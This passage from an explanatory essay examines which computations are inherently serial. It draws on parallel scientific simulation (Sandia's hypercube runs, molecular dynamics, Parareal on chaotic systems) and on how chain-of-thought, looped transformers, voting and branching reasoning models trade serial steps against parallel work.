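Some of the hardest thinking may lie outside P. Liu and colleagues say their hypothesis applies less directly there, because the total amount of computation becomes the main obstacle. Searching for a proof of a given length, for example, is believed to lie outside P. Checking one candidate proof is quick, and many workers can check different candidates at once, but there are too many candidates for any team to check them all.

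### Why there is no percentage

Even a problem that is inherently serial in the worst case can keep many workers busy. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels of 1,000. A thousand workers can evaluate it level by level in 1,000 rounds, a speedup of 1,000. Greenlaw and colleagues note that evaluating square circuits like this one is P-complete. For n gates, the level-by-level method takes √n rounds, which eventually outgrows every power of log n, but sometimes only for very large circuits. An NC method that took (log n)⁴ rounds would need about 158,000 rounds for a million gates, and would be faster than the level-by-level method only beyond about 10¹³ gates.

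Dividing the span by the work gives the serial fraction, measured on one worker, at which Amdahl's law would set the same limit on the speedup. The table gives this fraction for the level-by-level method and the method of finding odd and even by pairs.

| Task | Work (steps) | Span (rounds) | Equivalent serial fraction on one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
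| Circuit with 10,000 levels of 10,000 gates | 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Circuit with 10,000 levels of 100 gates | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| Odd or even number of 1s among 1,048,576 digits | about 1 million | 20 | 0.002% |

The first three rows are all instances of the circuit value problem, yet their serial fractions differ by a factor of 100. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the span grows with the size of the input and ignores constant factors, so it can't provide a serial fraction for cognition. Finding one would require measuring the work and span of actual thinking. The square circuits also show that the serial fraction can fall while the wait gets longer. A circuit with 100 million gates can use ten times as many workers as one with a million, but evaluating it still takes ten times as long.

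## What happened when scientific computing went parallel

Physical simulations resemble the square circuits. The computer can update all the cells of a grid at once, but each update depends on the results of the previous one. Programmers have timed such simulations on larger and larger machines since the 1980s, so there are measurements of the effect of adding processors.

### The Sandia experiments

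In 1985 Alan Karp challenged computer scientists to run a real scientific program at least 200 times faster on a general-purpose parallel machine than on one processor. Sandia's team collected his $100 prize in March 1988. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, describe the three programs they used. These simulated a sound wave striking a barrier, two layers of gas sliding past each other and curling into vortices, and a beam bending under a load. Each program divided its grid into 1,024 rectangular patches, one per processor.

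| Program | Fixed-size speedup | Serial fraction on one processor | Scaled speedup | Serial fraction on 1,024 processors | Serial fraction of the enlarged job on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wave | 637 | 0.06% | 1,020 | 0.34% | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| Bending beam | 502 | 0.1% | 1,019 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

Gustafson and colleagues calculated these serial fractions from the speedups, so the fractions include every kind of lost time. The fixed-size wave program took 12,780 seconds on one processor and 20 seconds on 1,024, where a perfect speedup would have given 12.5. Of the 7.5 seconds lost, 4.2 came from processors working less efficiently on tiny patches, 2.6 from exchanging messages, and 0.7 from loading the program and handling input and output. Hardly any of the loss came from steps that had to wait for earlier ones. The time steps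 did have to run in order (there were 1,600 of them in the gas program), but all the processors were busy during each one, so Amdahl's formula counts that time as parallel.

For the scaled run, each processor received a patch as large as the whole original grid. The wave program then had 1,024 times as many grid points and took 12,824 seconds, only 44 more than one processor had taken for the original grid. The increase was small mainly because each processor exchanges only the edges of its patch with its neighbours. Making a patch 32 times as long and wide gives it 32 times as much edge but 1,024 times as much interior. With the largest patches, each time step spent about three seconds on calculation and less than four milliseconds on communication.

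Some of the credit belongs to the programmers. Loading a program onto 512 processors one after another took 61 seconds. The programmers cut this to 1.3 seconds by having each processor that had a copy pass it on to others. They also found totals for the whole grid by combining results in pairs.

### Finer grids need more steps

The wave program ran for the same number of time steps on the large grid as on the small one. But this kind of simulation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one cell per step, so cells 32 times narrower need steps 32 times shorter. The large run therefore covered only 1/32 of the physical time. Following the wave for the full period would have taken nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. The scaled speedup would still have been about 1,020, because one processor would also have needed 32 times as long.

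The beam program repeatedly corrects an estimate until the answer settles. It has no time steps, but the number of corrections grows roughly in proportion to the length of the grid. One processor solved the coarse version in four and a half hours. The fine version needed more than a week on all 1,024 processors and would have taken about 20 years on one. The scaled speedup was excellent, but an engineer running the fine version on the larger machine would have waited much longer than an engineer running the coarse version on one processor.

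Doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional grid doubles the number of cells along each side, which makes eight times as many cells. Under the usual stability condition, it also doubles the number of time steps, so the work rises 16-fold and the span doubles.

| Resolution | Cells | Time steps | Work | Running time if processors increase in line with cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
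| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |

Scientists who keep the running time constant, as Gustafson recommended, get a smaller improvement. With 1,024 times as many processors, they can make a three-dimensional grid about 5.7 times finer, since 5.7⁴ is roughly 1,024. The finer grid needs 5.7 times as many time steps, so each step must finish 5.7 times sooner. Eventually messages between neighbouring processors take up the whole step, and adding processors can't make the grid any finer without lengthening the run.

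### Molecular dynamics

Simulations of molecules often have no finer grid to move to. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. According to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Unleash Multifold Speed Boost for Supercomputer Simulations of Molecules* (2026), such simulations make up more than 20% of the workload of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. A step typically covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), while many proteins take milliseconds to fold. At two femtoseconds per step, simulating one millisecond requires 500 billion consecutive steps.

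*Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) points out that other fields can use a bigger machine for larger problems or higher resolution, but most molecular simulations already include every atom of the system the scientist cares about. Faster progress therefore requires computing each time step faster, which is fixed-size speedup.

*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collected the highest published simulation speeds since 1964. Until about 2005 these rose in line with processor clock speeds, and scientists could use the gain for more atoms, longer simulations or more accurate forces. Then clock speeds levelled off and manufacturers added processors instead. Simulations kept getting bigger, with the first trillion-atom run in 2008, but the top speed on ordinary machines has not improved significantly since 2010. Processors have to exchange data at every step, and network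 delay limits how many steps they can take per second.

| Year | Machine | Processors | Atoms | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | IBM 704 | 1 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 2007 | Blue Gene/L | 213,000 | 386 million | 36 |
| 2017 | One graphics processor | 1 | 512 | 35,400 |
| 2021 | Anton 3 | 64 | 24,000 | 980,000 |
| 2023 | Supercomputer with A64FX chips | 1.9 million | 3.5 million | 6,600 |
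| 2024 | Cerebras wafer | about 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,144,000 |

The runs in the table use different models of the forces between atoms, so small differences between them mean little. But the graphics processor simulating 512 atoms completed five times as many steps per second as the machine with 1.9 million processors.

Anton is a series of computers that D. E. Shaw Research designed only for simulating biological molecules. The first could simulate ten microseconds of molecular motion a day for systems of tens of thousands of atoms. That was about 100 times faster than the supercomputers of the time, according to C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012). The conference abstract *Anton 3* (2021) describes the newest, which simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day on 512 nodes. A 64-node version has been available to outside researchers at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing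 Center since April 2025, according to PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*.

The Cerebras machine is more general. It is a single piece of silicon about the size of a dinner plate, with 850,000 processor cores that can each exchange a message with a neighbouring core in one clock cycle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world's largest chip* reports 699,000 steps per second for 800,000 tantalum atoms, 457 times the rate of Frontier, then the leading supercomputer with graphics processors. Perez and colleagues later reached 1.144 million steps per second by assigning several cores to each atom. With two-femtosecond steps, that is about 200 microseconds of simulated time a day, so simulating a millisecond takes about five days. They simulated metals, where the forces are simpler to compute than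 in a protein.

Both machines work in parallel, and the wafer has hundreds of thousands of cores. Their very short communication delays let many processors share the work of a single step that is already brief, but the 500 billion steps still happen one after another.

### Guessing the whole trajectory

Some mathematicians have tried to divide the time steps themselves among processors. If each of 50 processors simulates one fiftieth of the period, only the first has a known starting state. A method called Parareal first runs a fast, rough simulation of the whole period to estimate the starting states for the other 49. All 50 processors then run the accurate simulation on their own slices at once. The end of one slice usually doesn't match the estimated start of the next, so the rough simulation runs again, corrected for the errors so far, to produce better estimates.

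Every round makes at least one more slice exactly right, so 50 rounds are always enough. But 50 rounds would take longer than an ordinary simulation, and the speedup after k rounds can't exceed 50/k. Parareal is therefore useful only if the guesses improve quickly.

In chaotic systems, the guesses improve slowly. *Stochastic parareal* (2021) tests a version that uses many random variations of each guess. Its test case is the Lorenz system, three equations for a simplified convection current. With 50 time slices and 1,000 samples, the best runs took 16 rounds, and only about a quarter of runs did that well. This limits the speedup to about threefold, or about twofold if the rough simulation's steps take as long as the accurate ones.

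A small error in a chaotic system grows exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long it takes to grow about 2.7-fold. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) gives a Lyapunov time of 1.1 units for the Lorenz system and 14 for the Rössler system, which is also chaotic. The Lorenz test covered 18 units, long enough to multiply a small error by about 13 million. Over the same span, the error would grow less than fourfold in the Rössler system. A guess about the late slices of the Lorenz run is therefore almost worthless until the early slices are nearly exact, so the processors working on the late slices mostly do useless work.

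Turbulence is harder still. *Towards Scalable Parallel-in-Time Turbulent Flow Simulations* (2012) speeds up the dynamics of part of a Lorenz-like system and finds that Parareal converges proportionally more slowly. In a turbulent flow, the smallest, fastest eddies determine how quickly errors grow, but the simulation has to last for several turns of the largest ones. A longer simulation can be divided into more time slices that run in parallel, but Parareal then needs more iterations to converge.

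Newer methods make better use of each round. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and Zoltowski (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, analyse a method that starts with a guess for all T steps and replaces each step with a linear approximation near that guess. Processors can combine linear steps in pairs, like the conjuror's shuffles, and solve the whole approximate chain in about log T rounds. They then use the solution as the next guess and repeat. For predictable systems, where small errors die away, the total time grows no faster than (log T)², although constant factors and the extra work of combining steps reduce the gain. For chaotic systems, the method converges too slowly to be useful.

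*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, likewise treats predictability as the main influence on how fast they converge. This fits the conjecture that predicting many moving bodies is inherently serial, but the result covers particular methods, and others may do better. *Multigrid Reduction in Time for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2022) reports what it describes as the first known speedup on a chaotic problem, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, achieved by making the rough simulation follow the chaotic motion more closely.

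### When a bigger question will do

The essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* claims that most important scientific problems are highly serial. The Sandia results suggest that this is too strong, since all three programs ran at least 500 times faster on problems of a fixed size. But it has been easier to use extra processors to answer bigger questions than to answer the same questions faster, and this influenced which questions scientists asked. Perez and colleagues describe how the field moved towards very large systems that change quickly, such as metals under shock, and towards more accurate forces. The new machines helped much less with studying slow processes.

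A bigger simulation is a fair substitute for a faster one if the small simulation was misleading because of its size or coarse grid. For example, a weather forecaster whose grid is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm needs a finer grid more than a faster forecast, as long as the forecast is still ready in time to be useful.

Many short simulations can also replace a long one if the scientist wants an average or is waiting for a rare event. Suppose a protein waits 1,000 microseconds on average before it starts to fold, is equally likely to start at any moment, and then takes one microsecond to fold. One simulation takes 1,001 microseconds on average to show a complete fold, while the quickest of 1,000 simulations takes about two. This trial parallelism gives a speedup of about 500. The speedup would be much smaller if the protein had to pass through a series of slow stages, because every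 simulation would have to go through them all. Other methods push the molecule out of states where it gets stuck. Perez and colleagues note that these methods give more reliable averages but distort the natural motion, so they can't show how a material changes over time.

A larger simulation can't replace a longer one when the next decision depends on the outcome of one slow process. A chemist choosing which of two drugs to modify may need to know whether each stays attached to its target for a millisecond. With twice as many processors, the chemist can simulate both drugs at once, but each simulation takes just as long. Simulating a larger piece of the surrounding cell for a microsecond wouldn't show whether either drug stays attached for a millisecond.

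## How writing out reasoning gives a language model more serial steps

A language model, like a grid simulation, does most of its arithmetic in parallel but must do some of it in sequence. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes the result separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, but no layer can start until the one below it has finished. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token.

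Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A 100-layer model runs a one-line question and a hundred-page document through the same 100 layers. The document takes far more work, but the span, counted in layers, is the same.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

By 2023 theorists had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems with a number of levels that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still places essentially all known results for models without a chain of thought inside TC0.

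The class contains many useful tasks, such as adding a long column of numbers. It also contains the problem of deciding whether a list has an odd number of 1s, because majority gates can count. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the model cannot solve even that problem for long lists if it keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after every addition.

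Following the conjuror's five cups is probably outside TC0. Suppose a ball starts in place 1, and the conjuror swaps places 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4. The ball moves to place 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends in place 4. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes more rounds as the sequence grows (20 for about a million shuffles), so any fixed number of rounds is eventually too few. A theorem Barrington proved in 1986 implies that no other method works in a fixed number of rounds either, unless TC0 contains every problem that circuits of ordinary gates can solve in about log n levels, which few theorists expect.

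The theorem concerns arbitrarily long inputs. If one layer could carry out one round, 20 layers would be enough for a million shuffles, so the limit hardly matters for the cups at realistic lengths. A circuit with 1,000 levels of gates is a more serious obstacle, because a 100-layer model could evaluate it level by level only if each layer handled ten levels.

### Feeding each token back in

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. After writing a token, the model makes another forward pass with that token included in its input, so a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can run about 100,000 layers in sequence. For the cups, it can write "2, 5, 5, 4", working out each number from only the previous number and the next swap.

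This works only if the tokens carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. Each dot added a forward pass but passed on no intermediate result.

The theory of how much this adds dates from 2023 and early 2024. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written steps to the length of the input, n:

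| Written steps | Number if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | the same for every n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Run any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| About n² | 1 million | Decide whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | no single number | Solve exactly the problems in P |

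The second row holds even though ten extra forward passes make the chain of layers ten times longer. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 texts, so a parallel circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. A team can guess ahead in the same way with ten yes-or-no results. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that log n steps leave the model inside TC0, at least under their assumptions about how it rounds numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a slightly looser limit and knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. With 1,000 such tokens there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, too many for any circuit of reasonable size.

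For longer chains, Li and colleagues proved that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. The model handles one gate per token. It looks up which gate comes next and which two earlier values feed into it, uses attention to fetch those values, computes the gate's output and writes it down. For the nine-gate circuit described earlier, the text would begin with 0, 1, 1, the outputs of gates A, B and C, and end with 1, the circuit's output.

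This construction stores the circuit in the model and needs a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a single model can imitate a simple computer, one step per token, for inputs of any length, but they had to assume an idealized form of attention. Both results show that suitable parameter values exist, not that training will find them.

Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers from scratch. On shuffles of five objects, models without a chain of thought were in most cases right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five. Models that wrote out the result after each shuffle learned the task. Reading those results back made the difference. Other models were trained to predict the same intermediate results but never read them back, and they also did badly, so the extra information that the written steps gave the training process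 did not explain the improvement by itself.

### Looping inside the model

A written token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state that produces it consists of thousands of numbers. In latent thought, the model feeds back the internal state itself. A method called Coconut uses the final state at one position as the next input, instead of a token, and a looped transformer sends every position through the same layers again.

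In Xu and Sato's comparison, the number of written steps grows with the work (the number of gates in a circuit), and the number of looped passes grows with the span (the number of levels). For the nine-gate circuit, a chain of thought writes nine results, and a looping model needs about four passes. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, a chain of thought writes roughly a million results, and a looping model needs roughly 1,000 passes. The looping model's greater width acts like extra processors, letting it compute the gates in each level at the same time.

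They also proved that this advantage extends beyond particular graphs. With about (log n)² passes, a looping model can solve every problem that TC0-style circuits with about (log n)² levels can solve. A chain of thought with the same number of steps can solve only problems that circuits with about log n levels can solve, because guessing ahead compresses each batch of log n written steps into a fixed number of levels. If the deeper circuits are more powerful, as theorists expect, some problems need fewer loops than written steps. The same holds for higher powers of log n.

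Their experiments with small models fit this pattern:

| Task | Looped, 4 passes | Looped, 8 passes | Chain of thought, 8 steps | Chain of thought, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether a network connects two points | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

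The looped model solved the shuffles with six passes, which matches the log₂ 64 rounds needed to combine them in pairs. On the string task, it did worse than 64 written steps did, perhaps because eight passes were too few.

A pass through a looped model takes more computation than a written step, because the looped model recomputes every position on every pass, while a chain of thought computes only the newest one. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar, because a model writing one token spends most of that time fetching stored data and leaves much of the processor idle. Looping thus does more arithmetic to shorten the chain of serial steps, as the parallel method for running totals does.

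Chain of thought also has an advantage over looping because a model chooses written tokens partly at random. This lets it estimate how many solutions a problem has by sampling, much as a pollster estimates a vote. A looping model has no such randomness until it writes something. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, Xu and Sato proved that there are counting problems that chain of thought can approximate well and looping can't.

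### One long chain or several short ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long chain or several short ones. Short chains are usually combined by a majority vote on the final answer, which is a form of trial parallelism. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) compared the two approaches using a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to obey instructions such as "Think for 1024 tokens" by rewarding correct answers and penalizing any deviation from the requested length. On four mathematics benchmarks, with requested lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens, voting helped, in some cases by more than 10%, but it was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

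In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions. To lengthen its reasoning, they blocked the marker that would have ended it and inserted the word "Wait". Long chains from this model beat votes among up to 64 answers, but those answers came from the original model, before fine-tuning. The original scored 49.0% with a single answer, while the fine-tuned model scored 56.6% before forced lengthening and 59.6% after it. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of longer chains from that of fine-tuning.

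The two experiments cannot show that answering such questions is inherently serial, though Liu and colleagues cite both as evidence that it is. Whether a problem is inherently serial depends on how the number of rounds grows with the problem's size, and neither experiment varied the size. Voting is also a crude way to use parallel attempts, because no attempt can build on another.

In other experiments the same year, voting did better. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, used the 1.5-billion-parameter model from which Aggarwal and Welleck's model was derived. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, the accuracy of a single chain soon levelled off, and voting overtook it at the same total number of tokens. They then gave the model the opening of one of its own failed solutions, up to 1,600 tokens long, and let it continue. The longer the faulty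 opening, the less often the model recovered. Generating several chains gives the model more chances of a good opening than generating one long chain.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that repeatedly telling a model to continue could even lower its accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains gave about 22% more accuracy than one chain extended this way. Part of the loss may come from clutter in the long chain. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a method that keeps only a changing selection of earlier thoughts in the model's working memory. With this method, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of lengths and was much higher than with ordinary forced lengthening.

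### Why the results differ

Suppose a problem takes at least 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain of that length is right half the time, and further tokens don't help. With 12,000 tokens, one long chain is right 50% of the time. A vote among four chains of 3,000 tokens is right 75% of the time, if wrong answers never agree and ties are broken at random. With a perfect way to check answers, the four chains would succeed 94% of the time. Six chains of 2,000 tokens would all fail. It is therefore better to use extra tokens to lengthen a chain until it is long enough for the problem, and to run more chains after that. The minimum length plays the same role as the minimum time in a randomized search.

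This fits the two studies that used related models. Aggarwal and Welleck stopped at 3,600 tokens, where accuracy was still rising with length, whereas Wen and colleagues let each chain run up to 32,000 tokens, well past the point where accuracy levelled off. Training probably matters too. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to use the length it was given, while a model that is told to "Wait" after it has finished may not produce anything useful. No experiment here varied the two factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

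The difficulty of the question also matters, because a vote converges on the model's most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote among 25 attempts is right only about 15% of the time. A model can do better by reading the attempts than by taking a vote. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model made 16 attempts in parallel and then reasoned about them in a short serial stage, which often produced the right answer even when fewer than half of the attempts had it. This method still needs some of the attempts to contain something useful, and *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more samples.

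Revision has an advantage over independent attempts when each version exposes faults that the next can fix. In *UniT* (2026), a model that generated and edited images did as well with four successive versions of an image as with the best of ten independent ones.

All these comparisons use equal numbers of tokens, which means roughly equal work but not equal time. Wen and colleagues found that 16 chains running together on one graphics processor took less than twice as long as a single chain of the same length. Sixteen chains of 2,000 tokens would therefore finish in less than about an eighth of the time one 32,000-token chain takes. For a user in a hurry, voting can be the better choice even where it performs worse with the same number of tokens.

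### Why a long chain doesn't mean a long span

The length of a model's reasoning is usually an overestimate of the problem's span. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens contains three failed approaches and then a successful one, each 2,500 tokens long. If the approaches were independent, four copies of the model could have tried them at once and finished in the time it takes to write 2,500 tokens. If the third failure suggested the fourth approach, those two would still have to run in order.

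Real traces contain plenty of such material. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models that write long reasoning often succeed by recovering from failed attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that forcing a model to continue too many times could send it into repetitive loops. When they kept only solutions below a length limit, stricter limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short solutions, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

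Some of the extra length goes into checking. Aggarwal and Welleck show two attempts at the same problem about complex numbers. The 512-token attempt found a workable route but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, so its final answer was wrong. The 3,600-token attempt got the sum right and checked the square root that followed. The short attempt failed because of an addition error rather than a lack of serial steps, and a second model could have checked the sum while the first carried on. In the same study, a version of the model that only had to stay below a length limit often did better than one that had to hit the target exactly, using as few as half the tokens.

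Even a trace with no waste can be longer than the span, because a model writes out independent steps one after another in a chain of thought. The nine-gate circuit produces nine tokens, although its longest chain has four gates. A trace can also be shorter than the span, because each forward pass can do several steps without writing them down. Xu and Sato's models combined 64 shuffles correctly with 32 written steps. Finding the span of written reasoning would require working out which earlier results each step actually used.

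## Splitting one line of reasoning into branches

A chain of thought puts steps one after another even when they don't depend on each other, so some of the waiting is avoidable. Researchers have trained language models to mark the independent parts of their reasoning so that several copies of the model can write them at the same time. On competition mathematics, this has so far produced answers only slightly sooner.

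### Fork and join

ThreadWeaver, the 8-billion-parameter model that Lian and colleagues trained, first writes ordinary reasoning. Where the work divides, it writes a numbered list briefly describing each part. A simple program then sends the model one request per part, each containing all the text so far. The model writes these parts, called threads, at the same time, and no thread can read another. When the last thread finishes, the program adds them all to the original text, and the model continues from there. It can branch again later, but a thread can't itself branch. Programmers call this pattern fork-join.

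In one example, the model had to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). One thread looked for a formula that simplifies the product, while another estimated the value at about 0.09. After the threads joined, the model branched again, with one thread using the formula to get exactly 0.09 and the other repeating the numerical check. The exact calculation needed the formula from the first round, so the two rounds had to run in order.

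To teach the model this format, Lian and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 959 sequential solutions with parallel threads. In later training, they rewarded correct answers and gave only those answers a small bonus if the longest path through the threads was short compared with the total text.

### Subtasks and trials

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts branches into the two kinds described earlier, subtask parallelism and trial parallelism. For example, if a geometry solution needs two distances, separate subtasks can calculate them before the results are combined. In trial parallelism, each branch is an attempt that may fail.

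Their main example is the puzzle of making 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10 with basic arithmetic. The model DeepSeek-R1 tried 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21, then 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 = 27, then (9 + 9) × (10 − 6) = 72, and a few other combinations before it found 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. These calculations are trials, since only one has to succeed, and none uses the result of another, so separate threads could have tried them all at once.

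Zhang and colleagues' parallel version of this trace has three subtasks: (1) making 4 from 9, 9 and 10 to multiply by 6, (2) starting from 9 × 10, and (3) looking for simpler alternatives. Each subtask contains one or more trials, and the first trial of the second subtask solves the puzzle. Because the second subtask is enough on its own, the first two subtasks are also trials by the definition above, so whether something counts as a subtask or a trial depends partly on who classifies it.

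Zhang and colleagues measured how common each kind is by using a language model to divide reasoning traces into steps and label each step. They took the first 100 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection of mathematics problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

| Model | Trials among parallelizable steps, OpenMathReasoning | Trials among parallelizable steps, Humanity's Last Exam |
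|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 53.1% |

All nine models examined had a higher share of trials on the harder set. The 65.5% figure for DeepSeek-V4 is the share of trials among its parallelizable steps, and subtasks make up the other 34.5%. The 65.5% doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's reasoning could run in parallel, because a trace with very little to parallelize could have the same shares.

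The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini are also less certain, because their developers hide the full reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues had to use summaries. These might leave out many failed attempts. Even in a full trace, one failed attempt may have suggested the next, so not every attempt could have run in parallel.

### Measuring the speedup

Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, also called Parason, to use both kinds of branch. They report that the version with the largest reward for trials reached an average acceleration of 1.71 times and an average accuracy of 80.4% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, three sets of competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 1.27 times and 78.3%.

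This acceleration is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path. It compares the parallel model with a model that writes the same text sequentially, which a good sequential model might not do. Suppose two threads each spend 1,000 tokens on the same calculation. The ratio for that block is two, but the answer arrives no sooner than if one thread had done the calculation alone. Lian and colleagues found a real case where two threads both worked out how many times 5 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 42.

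They recommend comparing the longest path with the full length of a sequential model's reasoning, where both models start from the same base and have comparable training. The table compares this measure, the critical-path speedup, with the self-measured ratio on six sets of mathematics problems, with both averaged over individual problems.

| Benchmark | Sequential model, tokens | ThreadWeaver, longest path | Critical-path speedup | Self-measured ratio | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver |
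|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 16,900 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 24,000 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 12,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| MATH500 | 7,200 | 6,400 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 7,300 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 12,800 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 65.0% | 63.5% |

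On AIME 2025, ThreadWeaver's self-measured gain of 1.18 shrinks to 1.03. It wrote 27,300 tokens per problem, 11% more than the sequential model, and the extra text offset most of the gain from branching.

On Minerva Math the difference is reversed. ThreadWeaver wrote 8,400 tokens in total, compared with 10,600 for the sequential model, so it would have been about 1.26 times as fast even without running anything in parallel. As in Shi's sorting example, much of the apparent gain from extra workers comes from a change of method.

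The average speedup across all six benchmarks is 1.22, but the ratio of the average path lengths is only 1.14 because the long problems gained less. In a test on 50 problems from MATH500, running time fell from 162 seconds on one graphics processor to 142 on four, also a speedup of 1.14.

By the same standard, Parason looks less fast but still useful. Its most accurate version had an average longest path of 14,500 tokens on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC. Lian and colleagues' sequential model averaged about 16,300 tokens on the same four benchmarks, so the speedup is roughly 1.1. Another version, which Zhang and colleagues also penalized for long paths, averaged 12,100 tokens, for a speedup of about 1.3. The two versions scored 84.7% and 83.8%, compared with 81.1% for the sequential model. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently.

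Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, which describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons up to 4.6 times faster than one writing a token at a time. However, Lian and colleagues point out that this model writes shorter chains of thought than theirs. Wu and colleagues also found that earlier parallel systems went back to sequential writing in more than 30% of test cases.

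Branching more aggressively can also make answers worse. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the version with the best answers had a win rate of 52.3% in quality comparisons and a speedup of 1.21. The fastest version had a speedup of 1.93, but its win rate was 42.9%.

### More attempts in the same time

Branching can also improve accuracy without producing an answer sooner. Wen and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for an early wrong turn that further thinking doesn't repair. The model they tested recovered less often when the faulty opening was longer, which they explain by the bad start staying in the text and influencing everything after it.

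The ParaThinker model starts several separate paths from the question. Each path begins with a different marker, which training has linked to varied lines of reasoning. The model then reads all the paths and writes one answer. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 48.1% with eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each. The original model scored 26.1% with one path of up to 16,000 tokens and 27.4% with one of up to 128,000. Majority voting over eight of the original model's paths scored 41.0%, so reading the paths worked better than counting their answers.

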